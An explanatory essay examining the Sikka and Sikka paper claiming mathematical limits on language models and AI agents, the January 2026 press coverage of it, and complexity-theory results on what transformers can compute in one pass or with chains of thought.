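# What the Sikka paper on the limits of language models implies for AI agents and the businesses betting on them

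## What was claimed in January 2026

An AI agent is a computer program that carries out multi-step tasks with little human supervision. It is built on a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Besides recommending a hotel, as a chatbot can, an agent can book the room. Software companies sell agents to other businesses to automate office work, and investors have funded those companies expecting the agents to do the work well enough to earn the money back.

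In July 2025 Varin Sikka, of Stanford University, and his father, the software executive Vishal Sikka, posted a six-page paper, *Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025). It argues from the mathematics of computation that language models cannot carry out tasks above a certain complexity, that agents cannot do so either, and that one agent cannot reliably check another's work on such tasks. Hardly anyone outside the field noticed the paper until January 2026, when Steven Levy wrote about it in Wired. Gizmodo and Futurism then covered it too, and some readers believed that two researchers had proved the agent business could not succeed.

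The Sikka paper's timing probably helped it find readers, because it offered a mathematical reason for the failure of forecasts made a year earlier. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had written that in 2025 the first agents might “join the workforce” and change what companies produce. OpenAI's chief product officer, Kevin Weil, spoke of agents that would fill out paperwork and book hotel rooms. After the year ended, Newport looked back on these forecasts in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, taking it for granted in the title that they had failed.

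### Language models and agents

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the Sikkas' example, “walked” splits into “walk” and “ed”. The model takes a string of tokens and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. One of the likely tokens is added to the end of the string, and the longer string goes back through the model. Each run through the model, called a pass, yields one token, so an answer of 200 tokens takes 200 passes.

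A model represents each token as a list of d numbers, where d is usually in the thousands. During a pass, the model compares every token in the input with every other, a step called attention. With N tokens there are N × N pairs, and each comparison uses d numbers, so the step takes about N² · d operations. Sikka and Sikka treat this number as the upper limit, or ceiling, on the work a model can do in one pass.

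To show that the amount of computation does not depend on what the user asks, they also gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, two prompts of 17 tokens each. One asked for an explanation of renewable energy and the other posed a small algebra puzzle. The model performed exactly 109,243,372,873 operations for each.

Engineers turn a language model into an agent by running it in a loop and connecting it to tools, meaning software outside the model such as a database, a code interpreter or a booking system. If a manager asks an agent for a hotel room in Leeds under £100, a controlling program sends the model the request and a list of available tools. The model writes a few tokens that form a search command. The controlling program runs the search, adds the results to the text and starts the model again. The model may then write a booking command or another search with different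 dates, and the loop continues until it writes that the task is complete. Each pass through the model is the same next-token calculation as in a chatbot, but an agent makes many more of them, and other programs do part of the work in between.

The Sikkas' definition is looser. They call AI agentic when it is “capable of autonomous decision-making and goal-oriented behavior”, and their examples run from buying goods and booking travel to filing taxes and managing industrial equipment. IBM's definition, which the technology site The Register used when it reported on the paper, is no tighter. It covers software that mimics human decision-making to solve problems in real time and is built on language models. Neither definition specifies where the model stops and the surrounding software begins, and much of the later disagreement is about that boundary.

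### Complexity and big-O notation

Computational complexity is the study of how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the size of its input. Computer scientists write this growth rate in big-O notation.

Suppose a clerk checks n invoices for duplicates by comparing each one with every other. Ten invoices take 45 comparisons and twenty take 190. Doubling the number of invoices roughly quadruples the work, so the method takes O(n²) steps. Now suppose a customer sends one lump payment, and the clerk tries every combination of invoices to see which add up to it. Ten invoices have 1,024 combinations and twenty have 1,048,576. Each extra invoice doubles the work, which is exponential growth, written O(2ⁿ).

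Formally, a method takes O(n²) steps if there is some constant C such that, for every n above a certain size, the method never needs more than C · n² steps. Since C can be any number, the notation describes how fast the work grows but not how much work there is at a given size. A laptop can easily check twenty invoices even with the exponential method. Theorists also tend to apply the notation to the worst case, the hardest input of a given size, which may be far harder than the usual one. And a slow method doesn't prove that the task is hard, because a clerk who first sorts the invoices by number only has to compare neighbours and finds the same duplicates in far fewer steps.

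The Sikkas compare the work a model does in one pass with the work a task requires. The work in a pass grows with the square of the prompt's length. For some tasks that a person can describe in a prompt, the work required grows with the cube of the task's size, or exponentially. A large enough task of this kind needs more steps than the pass contains, and then, according to their theorem, the model “will unavoidably hallucinate”.

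"Hallucination" usually means a false statement that a language model presents as fact, such as an invented court case. The Sikkas use the word for any answer that a model gives without having done the computation the task required, so even a correct guess counts. They write that some responses above the ceiling must be wrong and that others “may accidentally be correct”, so the theorem does not imply that every such response is wrong.

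### The paper and its authors

The Sikkas posted the first version on 10 July 2025 on arXiv, a website where researchers share papers before peer review. They posted a second version the next day and a third on 15 July. In the comment field, they described the work as “6 pages; to be submitted to AAAI-26 after reviews”. AAAI-26 was the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, one of the field's large annual meetings.

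Whether the paper was accepted is unclear, because the comment records only a plan. The conference took place in Singapore from 20 to 27 January 2026, in the same days as the press coverage. According to AAAI (2026), its main track drew nearly 29,000 submissions, of which about 23,000 passed a first check against the rules and went to review. AAAI's overview of the 48 issues of proceedings lists subject areas but not individual titles, so it doesn't show whether the paper was accepted. Papernotes' *Hallucination Stations*, a third-party summary, lists the paper under AAAI 2026 but gives no volume or page, and its compiler may have copied the authors' stated plan. Futurism's reporter described the paper in January as not peer reviewed. Without better evidence of acceptance, it is safest to treat it as a preprint. Its uncertain status matters less than it would for a laboratory experiment,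 since the argument is short and anyone with the background can check it line by line.

Vishal Sikka was chief technology officer of the German business software company SAP. He studied under John McCarthy, who helped found the field of artificial intelligence and coin its name. Sikka signed the paper from Vianai Systems, his own company, whose website appears in the reference list among possible remedies for the limits he describes. The acknowledgements thank several senior computer scientists for advice and criticism, including Alan Kay, a pioneer of personal computing who also appears in the Wired article.

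The paper's practical advice is mild. Sikka and Sikka grant that language models have “obvious power and applicability”, but urge “extreme care” before applying them where accuracy matters or where problems are more than trivially complex. They also point to work on ways around the limits, including systems that combine a model with other components and methods that constrain a model with formal rules. They do not forecast the market for agents or discuss what companies earn or lose by using agents.

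Elsewhere in the same six pages the claims are much bolder, so a journalist could find support for either a careful story or an alarming one. The Sikkas write that agents “cannot correctly carry out” tasks above the ceiling, and that agents' attempts to verify one another's work “will in general not work”. Some of their examples come from ordinary commerce, including routing delivery vehicles, packing a warehouse, scheduling airline crews and verifying software. They also doubt that reasoning models help. These are language models trained to write out a long chain of intermediate tokens, called a chain of thought, before answering; OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 were the current examples in mid-2025. The Sikkas base this doubt on an intuition, give two brief reasons for it, and leave a rigorous analysis for later.

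### The coverage

Vishal Sikka was blunter in conversation than in the paper. “There is no way they can be reliable,” he told Wired about agents, and he agreed when the interviewer asked whether people should forget about agents running nuclear power plants. Landymore repeated the first remark in Futurism, in *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*.

But Vishal Sikka also told Wired that the paper concerns “a pure LLM” (large language model), and that engineers can build components around a model “that overcome those limitations”. This is consistent with his other statement, that agents are unreliable, only if he meant agents with nothing around the model to catch its errors. The paper does not make that distinction. Its theorem covers “an LLM, or an LLM-based agent”, and most agents on sale have at least some other software attached. His concession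 therefore withdraws a fair amount of what the paper appears to claim, and any summary that omits it would mislead readers about what he believes.

Levy, writing in Wired, expected agents to match human reliability eventually. He also included other views. Kay thought the Sikkas had posed their argument well enough to deserve comment from theorists of computation, but he considered the mathematical question beside the point and was more interested in what actually happens as people adopt the technology. Tudor Achim, a co-founder of Harmonic, which uses formal proof to check the output of language models, accepted that hallucination is intrinsic to the models but did not consider it simply a defect. He thought that a system that is to go beyond human intelligence must be able to come up with ideas nobody has told it, that most of these will be wrong, and that the sensible response is to check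 them.

Gizmodo's article, *AI Agents Are Poised to Hit a Mathematical Wall, Study Finds*, focused on the AI companies' largest ambition rather than on agents in general. Its writer described the companies as betting that language models will reach something like full autonomy if they get enough data, and remarked that a bet on infinite growth “might not have great odds of paying off”. According to the article, the paper puts “a much lower ceiling” on agents than the companies like to admit, and casts doubt on the idea that agents will lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do more or less any intellectual task a person can. The Sikkas do not mention general intelligence. Gizmodo's writer also accepted that the technology has its uses and will improve, so the wall in the headline applies to the companies' larger ambition, not to every agent that does routine work such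 as processing expense claims.

The article also credited the paper with “quite a bit of complicated math”, which is an overstatement. The formal proof is two sentences long, and the first relies mostly on a theorem from 1965. Brevity isn't a flaw in a proof, but the description may have led readers to think the math was more complicated than it is, and to defer to it.

Futurism went furthest, with a headline that described agents as "mathematically incapable of doing functional work". Nothing in the paper supports that. The Sikkas' argument covers tasks above a complexity ceiling, but "functional work" also includes tasks below it. Landymore added in the article that the level of complexity in question is "pretty low". That claim has slightly more support, because the Sikkas warn about problems of "non-trivial complexity", but they never work out what share of everyday work lies above the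 ceiling.

Landymore also tied the mathematics to business results. Some companies that cut staff in favour of agents soon found the agents nowhere near good enough, he wrote, “perhaps because they hallucinated so much”. He was right to hedge, since he was using a theoretical limit to explain disappointing software. He also mentioned a September 2025 paper in which OpenAI researchers conceded that models will never be fully accurate but denied that hallucinations are inevitable. The Futurism article closed with Sikka's remark about building components around a model, which shows that the paper's senior author thinks the problem is manageable, though someone who read only the headline would have learned nearly the opposite.

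The Register drew a more practical lesson. According to *Keep it simple, stupid*, Briefly's digest of its report, potential adopters of agents are being told to be wary, which is close to what the Sikkas advise. Amit Zavery, an executive at ServiceNow, disputed that the paper applied to his products. ServiceNow makes software that businesses use to manage internal requests and routine procedures, and sells agents to go with it. According to Briefly's *ServiceNow boasts of better bots thanks to experience*, Zavery said these agents depend less on a language model than the agents the Sikkas examined. The Sikkas had reasoned about agents in general and measured one small model, but had not examined any agents. Zavery has products to sell, but his reply rests on the same distinction that Vishal Sikka drew for Wired, between a bare model and a model with other software around it.

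By March, the story had lost most of its qualifications. In *AI and Hitting a Math Wall*, a post on a personal blog, Arnold (2026) shared Gizmodo's report as an explanation of how the technology “is about to hit a computational brick wall”. The Sikkas had given no date for reaching a limit. If their argument is right, the limit has existed since engineers built the first language model, and language models have done everything useful either within it or by working around it.

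### The dead-end argument

Put together, the boldest statements from the paper and the press make up an argument that runs from a fact about arithmetic to a loss of money. Nobody in January 2026 set it out in full. It needs five premises:

1. **One pass is limited.** In a single pass a language model can do only so much work, on the order of N² · d operations, and it cannot correctly carry out a computation that needs more.
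2. **Agents inherit the limit.** An agent that runs on a language model is subject to the same limit, both when it carries out a task and when it checks a result, whether its own or another agent's.
3. **Office work exceeds the limit.** Much of the work that companies want to hand over to agents needs more computation than the limit allows.
4. **Exceeding the limit makes agents too unreliable to use.** When agents take on such work they go wrong so often, or so unpredictably, that a business cannot depend on them.
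5. **Unreliable agents lose the money.** The companies that buy agents, and the investors who finance the sellers, will therefore not get back what they have spent.

The first two premises are the Sikkas' own. For the third, they give examples such as crew scheduling and software verification, but they don't claim that office work as a whole is like this. That broader claim comes from Landymore's headline and his phrase "pretty low". The fourth is roughly what Vishal Sikka told Wired, but it leaves out his concession about added components. The fifth is closest to Gizmodo's description of a bet with poor odds, but that bet was on human-like autonomy, which is much more than a company is betting on when it buys an agent to sort invoices.

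Each premise depends on those before it. If agents can get past the limit on a single pass, the difficulty of office work no longer matters to the argument. If office work mostly stays under the limit, something else must make agents unreliable at it. In either case, agents might still disappoint their buyers, and investors can lose money even on products that work well, but the Sikkas' theorem would not be the cause.

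## The limit on a single pass through a model

The first premise of the dead-end argument is that a language model can do only a limited amount of work in one pass, and that N² · d measures that amount. There is such a limit, and other researchers have proved it better than the Sikkas did, but N² · d is the wrong measure of it.

### Where N² · d comes from

Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer. A transformer sends its input through a fixed number of layers, one after another, as Kolaitis and Sengupta explain in their survey of the theory, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026). Each layer takes in N lists of d numbers, one per token, and outputs N new lists of the same length.

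In the attention step, each layer computes three more lists from each token's list, called the query, the key and the value. To work out how much token i should draw on token j, the layer multiplies the query of i by the key of j, number by number, and adds up the products. This takes d multiplications and about as many additions, so scoring all N² pairs of tokens takes about N² · d multiplications. The layer then converts each token's scores into weights that add up to 1 and takes a weighted average of all the value lists, which requires another N² · d multiplications. In chatbots, each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it, which roughly halves the number of pairs but doesn't change the big-O estimate.

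Producing the queries, keys and values adds on the order of N · d² operations for the whole prompt, because each one comes from multiplying a token's d numbers by a table of up to d × d learned numbers. Sikka and Sikka give the total for attention as N² · d + N · d², then drop the second term because some models now accept a million tokens or more while d stays in the thousands. That is reasonable for a million-token prompt, but the second term is the larger one when the prompt has fewer than d tokens.

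### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 1 in the Sikkas' paper concerns a prompt of N tokens that contains a task “of complexity O(n³) or higher”. The size of the task, n, is smaller than N because the prompt has to describe the task and usually contains other words too. The Sikkas conclude that a model, or an agent built on one, must hallucinate when it responds to such a prompt.

Their proof relies on the time-hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965. Roughly, the theorem states that a computer with more time can solve more problems. For example, some program can answer a yes-or-no question about any input of n symbols in about n³ steps, though no program can answer that question in about n² steps.

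The usual proof constructs such a question. The input is the text of a computer program. A referee program runs the input program on its own text for about n² steps, then gives the opposite answer. No program that finishes within that many steps can always match the referee, because when given its own text, it would have to give the opposite of its own answer. The referee needs somewhat more than n² steps, because running another program step by step adds overhead, but n³ steps are enough.

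Hartmanis and Stearns proved that some harder problems exist, but the example that comes out of their proof is a question about programs reading their own text and doesn't involve multiplying matrices or scheduling airline crews. In the second sentence of their own proof, the Sikkas nevertheless conclude from this result that models will fail at any task requiring more time than the ceiling allows, “such as the ones in our examples”. No theorem is needed to show that a task can't be finished in fewer steps than it requires. The hard part is showing that a particular task requires that many steps, and the Sikkas don't do this for their examples.

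The Sikkas call a task O(n³) when they know a method that takes that many steps, but a faster method may exist, as it did for the clerk with the duplicate invoices. To show that a task exceeds the limit, someone has to prove that every possible method is too slow, including methods nobody has thought of yet.

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou call such proofs “rare and hard to come by” in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024). One example concerns the clerk's task of checking whether all the items in a list are different. In November 2026 an internal OpenAI model proved that this takes at least n times a power of log n steps, which is more than linear. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, earlier proofs for problems of this kind had never got beyond a linear bound in the standard model of computation by circuits. The new bound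 is still far below the n² steps of comparing every pair.

One problem on the Sikkas' list has a proven lower bound of the right kind. The problem is to decide whether a Petri net (a diagram used to model processes such as a production line) can ever reach a given state, which is extraordinarily hard in the worst case. They also list the Floyd-Warshall method, which finds the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network in cubic time, but they don't prove that the problem requires that much time.

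A simpler problem is that the theorem, as the Sikkas state it, makes no exception for short prompts. If the limit is N² · d operations, a task that needs n³ steps cannot exceed it when N is no more than d, because n is smaller than N and so n³ < N³ ≤ N² · d. The small Llama model that the Sikkas measured has d = 3,072, according to a configuration file on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. For that model, no task of n³ steps could exceed the limit in a prompt of up to 3,072 tokens, which is several pages of text.

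A weaker statement does follow from Hartmanis and Stearns. If the work in a pass grows roughly with the square of the prompt's length, then some problem solvable in roughly cubic time exists that no such model can answer correctly in one pass for every input. This limit is real, but the problem may have no practical use.

### Multiplying matrices

The Sikkas use matrix multiplication as an example of a task that is too complex for a language model. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. Each entry in the product of two matrices is calculated by multiplying a row of the first by a column of the second, entry by entry, and adding up the results. The product of two n-by-n matrices has n² entries and each takes n multiplications, so this method takes n³ multiplications in all.

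But the model has to read the matrices first. They contain 2n² numbers, and each number takes at least one token, so N is at least 2n². The ceiling, N² · d, is therefore at least 4n⁴ · d, which is always more than n³. Multiplying two 100-by-100 matrices takes a million multiplications, while the ceiling for the Llama model is about 1.2 trillion operations. The gap widens for larger matrices, since the ceiling grows with the fourth power of n and the work with the third. By the Sikkas' own measure, then, a model can perform far more operations than matrix multiplication needs.

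The Sikka paper says that the model fails once the dimensions of the matrices exceed its vocabulary size, which is the number of different tokens it can use, but doesn't explain why that number should matter. The Llama model's vocabulary has more than 128,000 tokens. Two square matrices of that size contain about 33 billion numbers, while the model accepts at most 131,072 tokens at once. Even at one token per number, the largest pair of equal square matrices that fits is 256 by 256, which leaves no room for an instruction to multiply them.

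Matrix multiplication doesn't require a cubic number of operations either. The Sikkas call their method naive, and faster ones have existed since 1969, when Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81 operations. In 2026 OpenAI proved that an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, is possible. Its proof did not give a procedure for the multiplication, but *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) supplies one. Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026) reached the same bound more directly in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*. On 24 November, OpenAI released a proof that 9/4 is the exact exponent, so no method can have a lower one, as Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). These exponents describe how the work grows with matrix size, and a method with a lower exponent can still be slower on matrices of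 ordinary size. It took more than half a century of study to find out how much work this task requires, and most office tasks have not been studied in this way.

### Listing every string

The Sikkas' other worked example is to list all n^k strings of k tokens that can be made from a set of n tokens. With n = 2 and k = 20, there are 1,048,576 strings, or about 21 million tokens of output. With k = 100, there are about 10³⁰ strings, and a computer printing a billion of them every second would need about 40 trillion years.

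No language model, person or other computer can complete that list, because it is too long to write down. But each step is easy. If the two tokens are 0 and 1, for example, each step only requires adding one to the previous binary number. So the example doesn't show how much a model can work out in a single pass.

The Sikkas mistakenly extend the example to "any variant of it", including the question of how many such strings there are. The answer is n^k, which can be calculated without listing the strings. For two tokens and k = 100, repeated squaring, with an extra multiplication by 2 where needed, gives the 31-digit answer in eight multiplications. Listing and counting the strings would take far longer, but the Sikkas have again treated the time one method takes as the time the task requires.

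### What the Llama measurement shows

The Sikkas write that a model performs approximately N² · d operations on an input of N tokens. For the Llama model in their test, with d = 3,072 and an input of 17 tokens, the formula gives 887,808 operations. The measured count was 109,243,372,873, about 123,000 times as many.

Some of the difference arises because attention takes place in each of the model's 28 layers, which brings the total to about 25 million. Each layer also does N² · d multiplications twice, once for the scores and once for the averages, and each multiplication comes with an addition. That makes about 99 million operations, less than a tenth of one percent of the measured total.

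Nearly all the remaining operations come from the model's parameters, the numbers it learns in training. According to NVIDIA's *Model Information*, this model has 3.21 billion of them. For each token, the model uses nearly every parameter in one multiplication and one addition, or two operations per parameter. For 17 tokens, two times 3.21 billion times 17 is about 109.1 billion operations, which matches the measurement almost exactly. For short prompts, the number of operations grows in proportion to N, and the quadratic term hardly matters. Attention requires as many operations as the rest of the model only at around 19,000 tokens.

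O(N² · d) still correctly describes how the computation in attention grows for very long inputs. But the notation leaves out constant factors that are enormous here, so N² · d is not a count of the operations available. The Sikkas compare it with the number of steps in a task throughout their paper, but that comparison can't show that the model will fail.

The measured count was the same for both prompts, which supports their point that a model can't spend longer on a harder question within a single pass. But the figure matches only one pass over the prompt. One of the prompts asked for an explanation of renewable energy, and writing it would take the model hundreds more passes, each adding more operations.

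The number of operations is also a poor guide to what models get wrong. In early 2023, Nouha Dziri of the Allen Institute for AI and her colleagues asked GPT-4 to multiply pairs of numbers. It was right 59% of the time with three-digit numbers and 4% of the time with four-digit numbers, according to Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations*. Multiplying two four-digit numbers by hand takes sixteen single-digit multiplications and some addition. The model was old and the test was small, but GPT-4 can't have failed for lack of operations.

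### Depth and the class TC⁰

Most theorists who study the limits of a single pass look at depth, the number of steps that must happen in sequence. A pass may contain a hundred billion operations, but most of them happen in parallel. Only the layers run one after another, and the Llama model has 28 of them whether the prompt has 17 tokens or 100,000. A long chain of steps, each depending on the one before, can therefore be too much for a single pass even when the total work is tiny.

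Theorists make this precise by comparing transformers with circuits built from simple gates. AND, OR and NOT gates act on true-or-false values as their names suggest, and a majority gate outputs "true" if more than half of its inputs are true. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path through it. TC⁰ is the class of problems that such circuits can solve at some fixed depth, however long the input. The number of gates may grow with the input, but no faster than a fixed power of its length.

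Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a single pass through a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰. They assumed that the number of bits the model uses to store each number grows with the logarithm of the prompt's length. Their proof replaces each part of a layer with a circuit of fixed depth, using the majority gates needed for the averages in attention. Because the number of layers is fixed, the combined circuit also has a fixed depth. Chiang showed in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (2024) that the limit holds even with more precise arithmetic. According to *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026), it also holds when the model uses a longer list of numbers for each token, even if the list's length grows with the input.

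TC⁰ still contains many kinds of computation. Chiang's list includes multiplying and dividing very long numbers and adding up long columns of them. Each entry in a product of two matrices is a sum of products, so matrix multiplication is in TC⁰ as well. The depth limit therefore doesn't rule out matrix multiplication, though a particular trained model may still be unable to do it.

Chiang's example of a problem that probably isn't in TC⁰ looks much easier. It is evaluating formulas such as (0 AND NOT 1) OR (NOT 0 AND 1), where 1 means true and 0 means false. Here the first bracket is 0 and the second is 1, so the whole formula is true. Longer formulas can have brackets inside brackets to any depth, and a person can work through them from the inside out in about as many steps as there are symbols, far fewer than N² · d. Yet no single pass can evaluate all such formulas correctly unless TC⁰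 equals the class NC¹, which most theorists doubt. So nested formulas are within the Sikkas' ceiling even though they are probably too hard for a single pass. Matrix multiplication, the Sikkas' example of a task that is too hard, is within both their ceiling and TC⁰.

The circuit results also have gaps. Most of the impossibility claims depend on unproven assumptions like the one about NC¹. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that nobody even knows whether TC⁰ is smaller than the class of problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The results also apply only to inputs that are “large enough”, in Merrill and Sabharwal's phrase, and there is no general way to tell how large that is, so a model may handle every formula that anyone actually gives it. Merrill and Sabharwal's proof also doesn't cover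 a model that reads its own earlier output, as chatbots and agents do.

### Putting two facts together

Peng and his co-authors proved a limit without relying on any unproven assumption, though it applies only to a single layer. Suppose a prompt states that Frédéric Chopin's father was Nicolas Chopin and that Nicolas Chopin was born on 15 April 1771, and then asks for the birthday of Frédéric's father. To answer, a model has to look up the father and then the father's birthday. Mathematicians call this function composition, because the result of the first lookup is the input to the second.

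The proof uses three imaginary people. Grace has the list of fathers, Faye has the list of birthdays, and Xavier has the name in the question. Grace and Faye can send messages to Xavier but not to each other. Grace also knows whom the question is about, so she can tell Xavier the father's name. Faye doesn't know which father Grace found, so to be safe she has to send her whole list. If the list has n entries, each with n possible values, that takes n · log₂ n bits.

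In an attention layer, Faye can't send that much. Attention reduces its input to weighted averages, so the birthday list reaches Xavier's token as only a few numbers, however long the list is. A layer runs several copies of attention, called heads, in parallel. With H heads, each producing d numbers of p bits, at most H · (d + 1) · p bits get through. If this is less than n · log n, two different birthday lists must produce the same message, and Xavier will be wrong about at least one of them.

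The Llama model has 24 heads per layer, and each head produces 128 numbers. At 16 bits per number, the formula gives a limit of 49,536 bits that a single layer can pass on, which is too few once the lists have more than about 4,100 names. With 10,000 names, the layer must get at least a fifth of the answers wrong, averaged over all possible lists and questions. But the actual model has 28 layers, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't hold for more than one. For deeper models, they rely on unproven assumptions similar to those behind the TC⁰ results.

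Chen, Peng and Wu closed part of this gap in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024). They considered a longer chain of lookups, in which each step uses the result of the one before. They proved that, for any fixed number L, a model with L layers can't complete a certain chain of L lookups on long enough inputs unless its layers are very wide. A small model with one more layer can do it, and so can a model with a single layer if it writes down the result of each lookup as it goes.

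This theorem covers real architectures and relies on no unproven assumptions, but it applies only to extremely long prompts. For a model with the Llama model's dimensions and 28 layers, the length of the prompt in tokens would be a number with more than 10³⁴ digits. The theorem establishes that depth matters, but it can't be used to predict where any existing model will fail. Peng told Quanta Magazine, “If your model gets larger, you can solve much harder problems”, but added that the problems can grow too, and then even the larger model struggles.

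Theorists can now find the exact limit for very small models. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) examines parity, which is whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. One layer with k heads can determine this for strings of k digits but not for strings of k + 1. A layer with 24 heads therefore fails at 25 digits, although a person could do the task by counting the ones. Nobody has a result this exact for a full-size model doing practical work.

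So the first premise is true if it means only that some tasks are beyond a single pass. The Sikkas' proof doesn't establish which tasks those are, and N² · d is the wrong quantity for finding out. A company that wants to know whether a model can check an expense claim in one pass would learn more by testing the model on a few hundred old claims than by counting operations.

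## Whether the limit carries over to agents that take many steps

The second premise of the dead-end argument is that an agent has the same limit as the model inside it. Sikka and Sikka build this into their theorem, arguing that people can give an agent any task they can give a language model, including tasks above the ceiling. This shows that agents will be given hard tasks, but not how much work an agent can do on them. An agent may run its model thousands of times on a single task.

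### One clock cycle and many

On the discussion site Lobsters, the user hwayne compared the Sikkas' argument to claiming that a processor can't sort a list because it does a fixed amount of work in each clock cycle. A clock cycle lasts less than a billionth of a second, roughly enough time for one simple instruction. A processor can't sort a long list in one cycle, so it runs for millions of cycles. In hwayne's view, the Sikkas confused the work done to produce one token with the work done to produce the whole output.

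Their example of listing every string supports this. They describe the model as computing each token separately, in N² · d operations, but then compare the entire list with just one of those computations. The small Llama model they measured needs at least 6.4 billion operations for each further token, or two per parameter. An answer of 10,000 tokens therefore takes at least 64 trillion operations, nearly 600 times the figure they reported.

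The extra operations help because each pass can use the output of earlier passes. Within one pass, only the model's 28 layers run in sequence. If the model writes down an intermediate result, the next pass can start from it and add another 28 layers of work. So the depth of the computation, which is the real constraint on a single pass, grows with the length of the answer.

The comparison leaves out two advantages of a processor. A processor has a separate memory for intermediate results, while a bare language model has only its text. Language models also make mistakes often, whereas a processor hardly ever gets an instruction wrong. Theorists have largely settled whether text can serve as memory, but experiments are needed to show how much the mistakes matter.

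### Text as working memory

The usual way to prove that a device can do whatever a computer can is to show that it can imitate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. The machine has a tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol, a head that sits over one cell at a time, an internal state, and a table of rules. At each step, it reads the symbol under the head and looks up the rule for that symbol and the machine's current state. The rule determines which symbol to write, whether to move the head left or right, and which state comes next. Any program that runs on a laptop could run on a Turing machine, though more slowly.

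In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved that a transformer can carry out t steps of a Turing machine by writing t tokens. Each token records the new state, the symbol written and the direction of the move for one step. To compute the next step, the transformer needs the current state, which is in the latest token. It also needs the symbol now under the head, which is harder to find because no single token holds the whole tape.

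Kolaitis and Sengupta describe how the transformer finds this symbol. It adds up the moves so far to get the head's position, finds the last time the head was there, and looks up what the machine wrote then. Suppose the head starts at cell 1. The machine writes A and moves right, writes B and moves right, then writes C and moves left. The head is now back at cell 2, where the machine wrote B at the second step, so the symbol to read is B. The search takes the same number of layers however long the tape is.

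Adding up the moves is awkward because attention produces averages instead of sums. After i steps, the transformer has only the fraction x/i, not the head's position x itself. Cell 2 appears as 2/4 after four steps and as 2/8 after eight, so two visits to the same cell look different. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this by also computing 1/i and treating the pair (x/i, 1/i) as an arrow. For cell 2, the arrow is (2/4, 1/4) after four steps and (2/8, 1/8) after eight, which is half as long but points in the same direction. Transformers routinely rescale such arrows to a standard length, which makes these two identical. Attention can then match the present position with the earlier visit.

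The problems a transformer can solve in this way depend on how many tokens it writes before answering. The table combines Merrill and Sabharwal's results with others from a survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta.

| Tokens before the answer, for an input of n tokens | Problems the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | All that a Turing machine can solve in about n steps, and none that take it much more than n² |
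| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |
| No limit | All that any computer can solve |

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Two of the Sikkas' examples, multiplying matrices and finding the shortest routes between all points in a network, take polynomial time, so a transformer that writes enough tokens can do both. A transformer probably can't evaluate nested true-or-false formulas in a single pass, but it can if it writes a chain of tokens only about as long as the formula.

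These proofs idealise the transformer. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, attention divides its weight equally among the highest-scoring tokens and ignores the rest, whereas real attention gives every token some weight. Each token can draw on earlier tokens but not on itself, and a layer can rescale a chosen part of a token's list of numbers. The bits used to store each number grow with the logarithm of the total length. Some of these assumptions matter less than they seem to. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof that a transformer with ordinary attention can also imitate any Turing machine if its chain has no length limit.

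Real models accept only a limited number of tokens at once, so none of them is literally a Turing machine, but neither is a laptop, whose memory is also limited. An agent that keeps notes in files can store more than a model alone. More seriously, Merrill and Sabharwal warn that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of passes “is likely intractable in practice”.

### How long the chain has to be

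Chains of thought have their own version of the time-hierarchy theorem, the 1965 result on which the Sikkas base their proof. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, November 2026) proves that allowing slightly longer chains always makes more problems solvable. For any reasonable token limit r(n) of at least n, where n is the length of the input, some problem needs more than r(n) tokens but no more than about r(n)^(1+ε), however small ε > 0 is. For example, a transformer can answer some yes-or-no question with about n^2.01 tokens but not with about n². The proof uses the same idealised transformer, with a few further assumptions.

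Le and his co-authors started from known methods for making transformers and Turing machines imitate each other. A transformer needs only about one token for each step of the machine, but a machine using the known method can need up to about r(n)³ steps to imitate r(n) tokens. Together, these results show only that r(n)⁹ tokens are better than r(n). To sharpen this, they added filler symbols to the end of the input. This makes a chain of a given length shorter relative to the input, which let them show that if r(n)^(1+ε) tokens were no better than r(n), then r(n)^(1+2ε) would be no better either. Repeating the argument would eventually contradict the result for r(n)⁹.

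So for any fixed length of run, there are some problems an agent can't solve, and a slightly longer run would let it solve some of them. A correct theorem about agents along the Sikkas' lines would have to specify how long the agent runs, but theirs specifies only the length of the prompt.

In *Reasoning About Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) worked out how many tokens a model needs for particular tasks. They represented the model as a device that can carry only a fixed amount of information from one part of its text to another each time it writes a token. The number of tokens such a device must write grows at least in proportion to the length of the input for three tasks: deciding whether a string has more ones than zeros, finding two numbers in a list whose sum with the last number is a multiple of a given number, and deciding whether a network of one-way links contains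 a route between two points.

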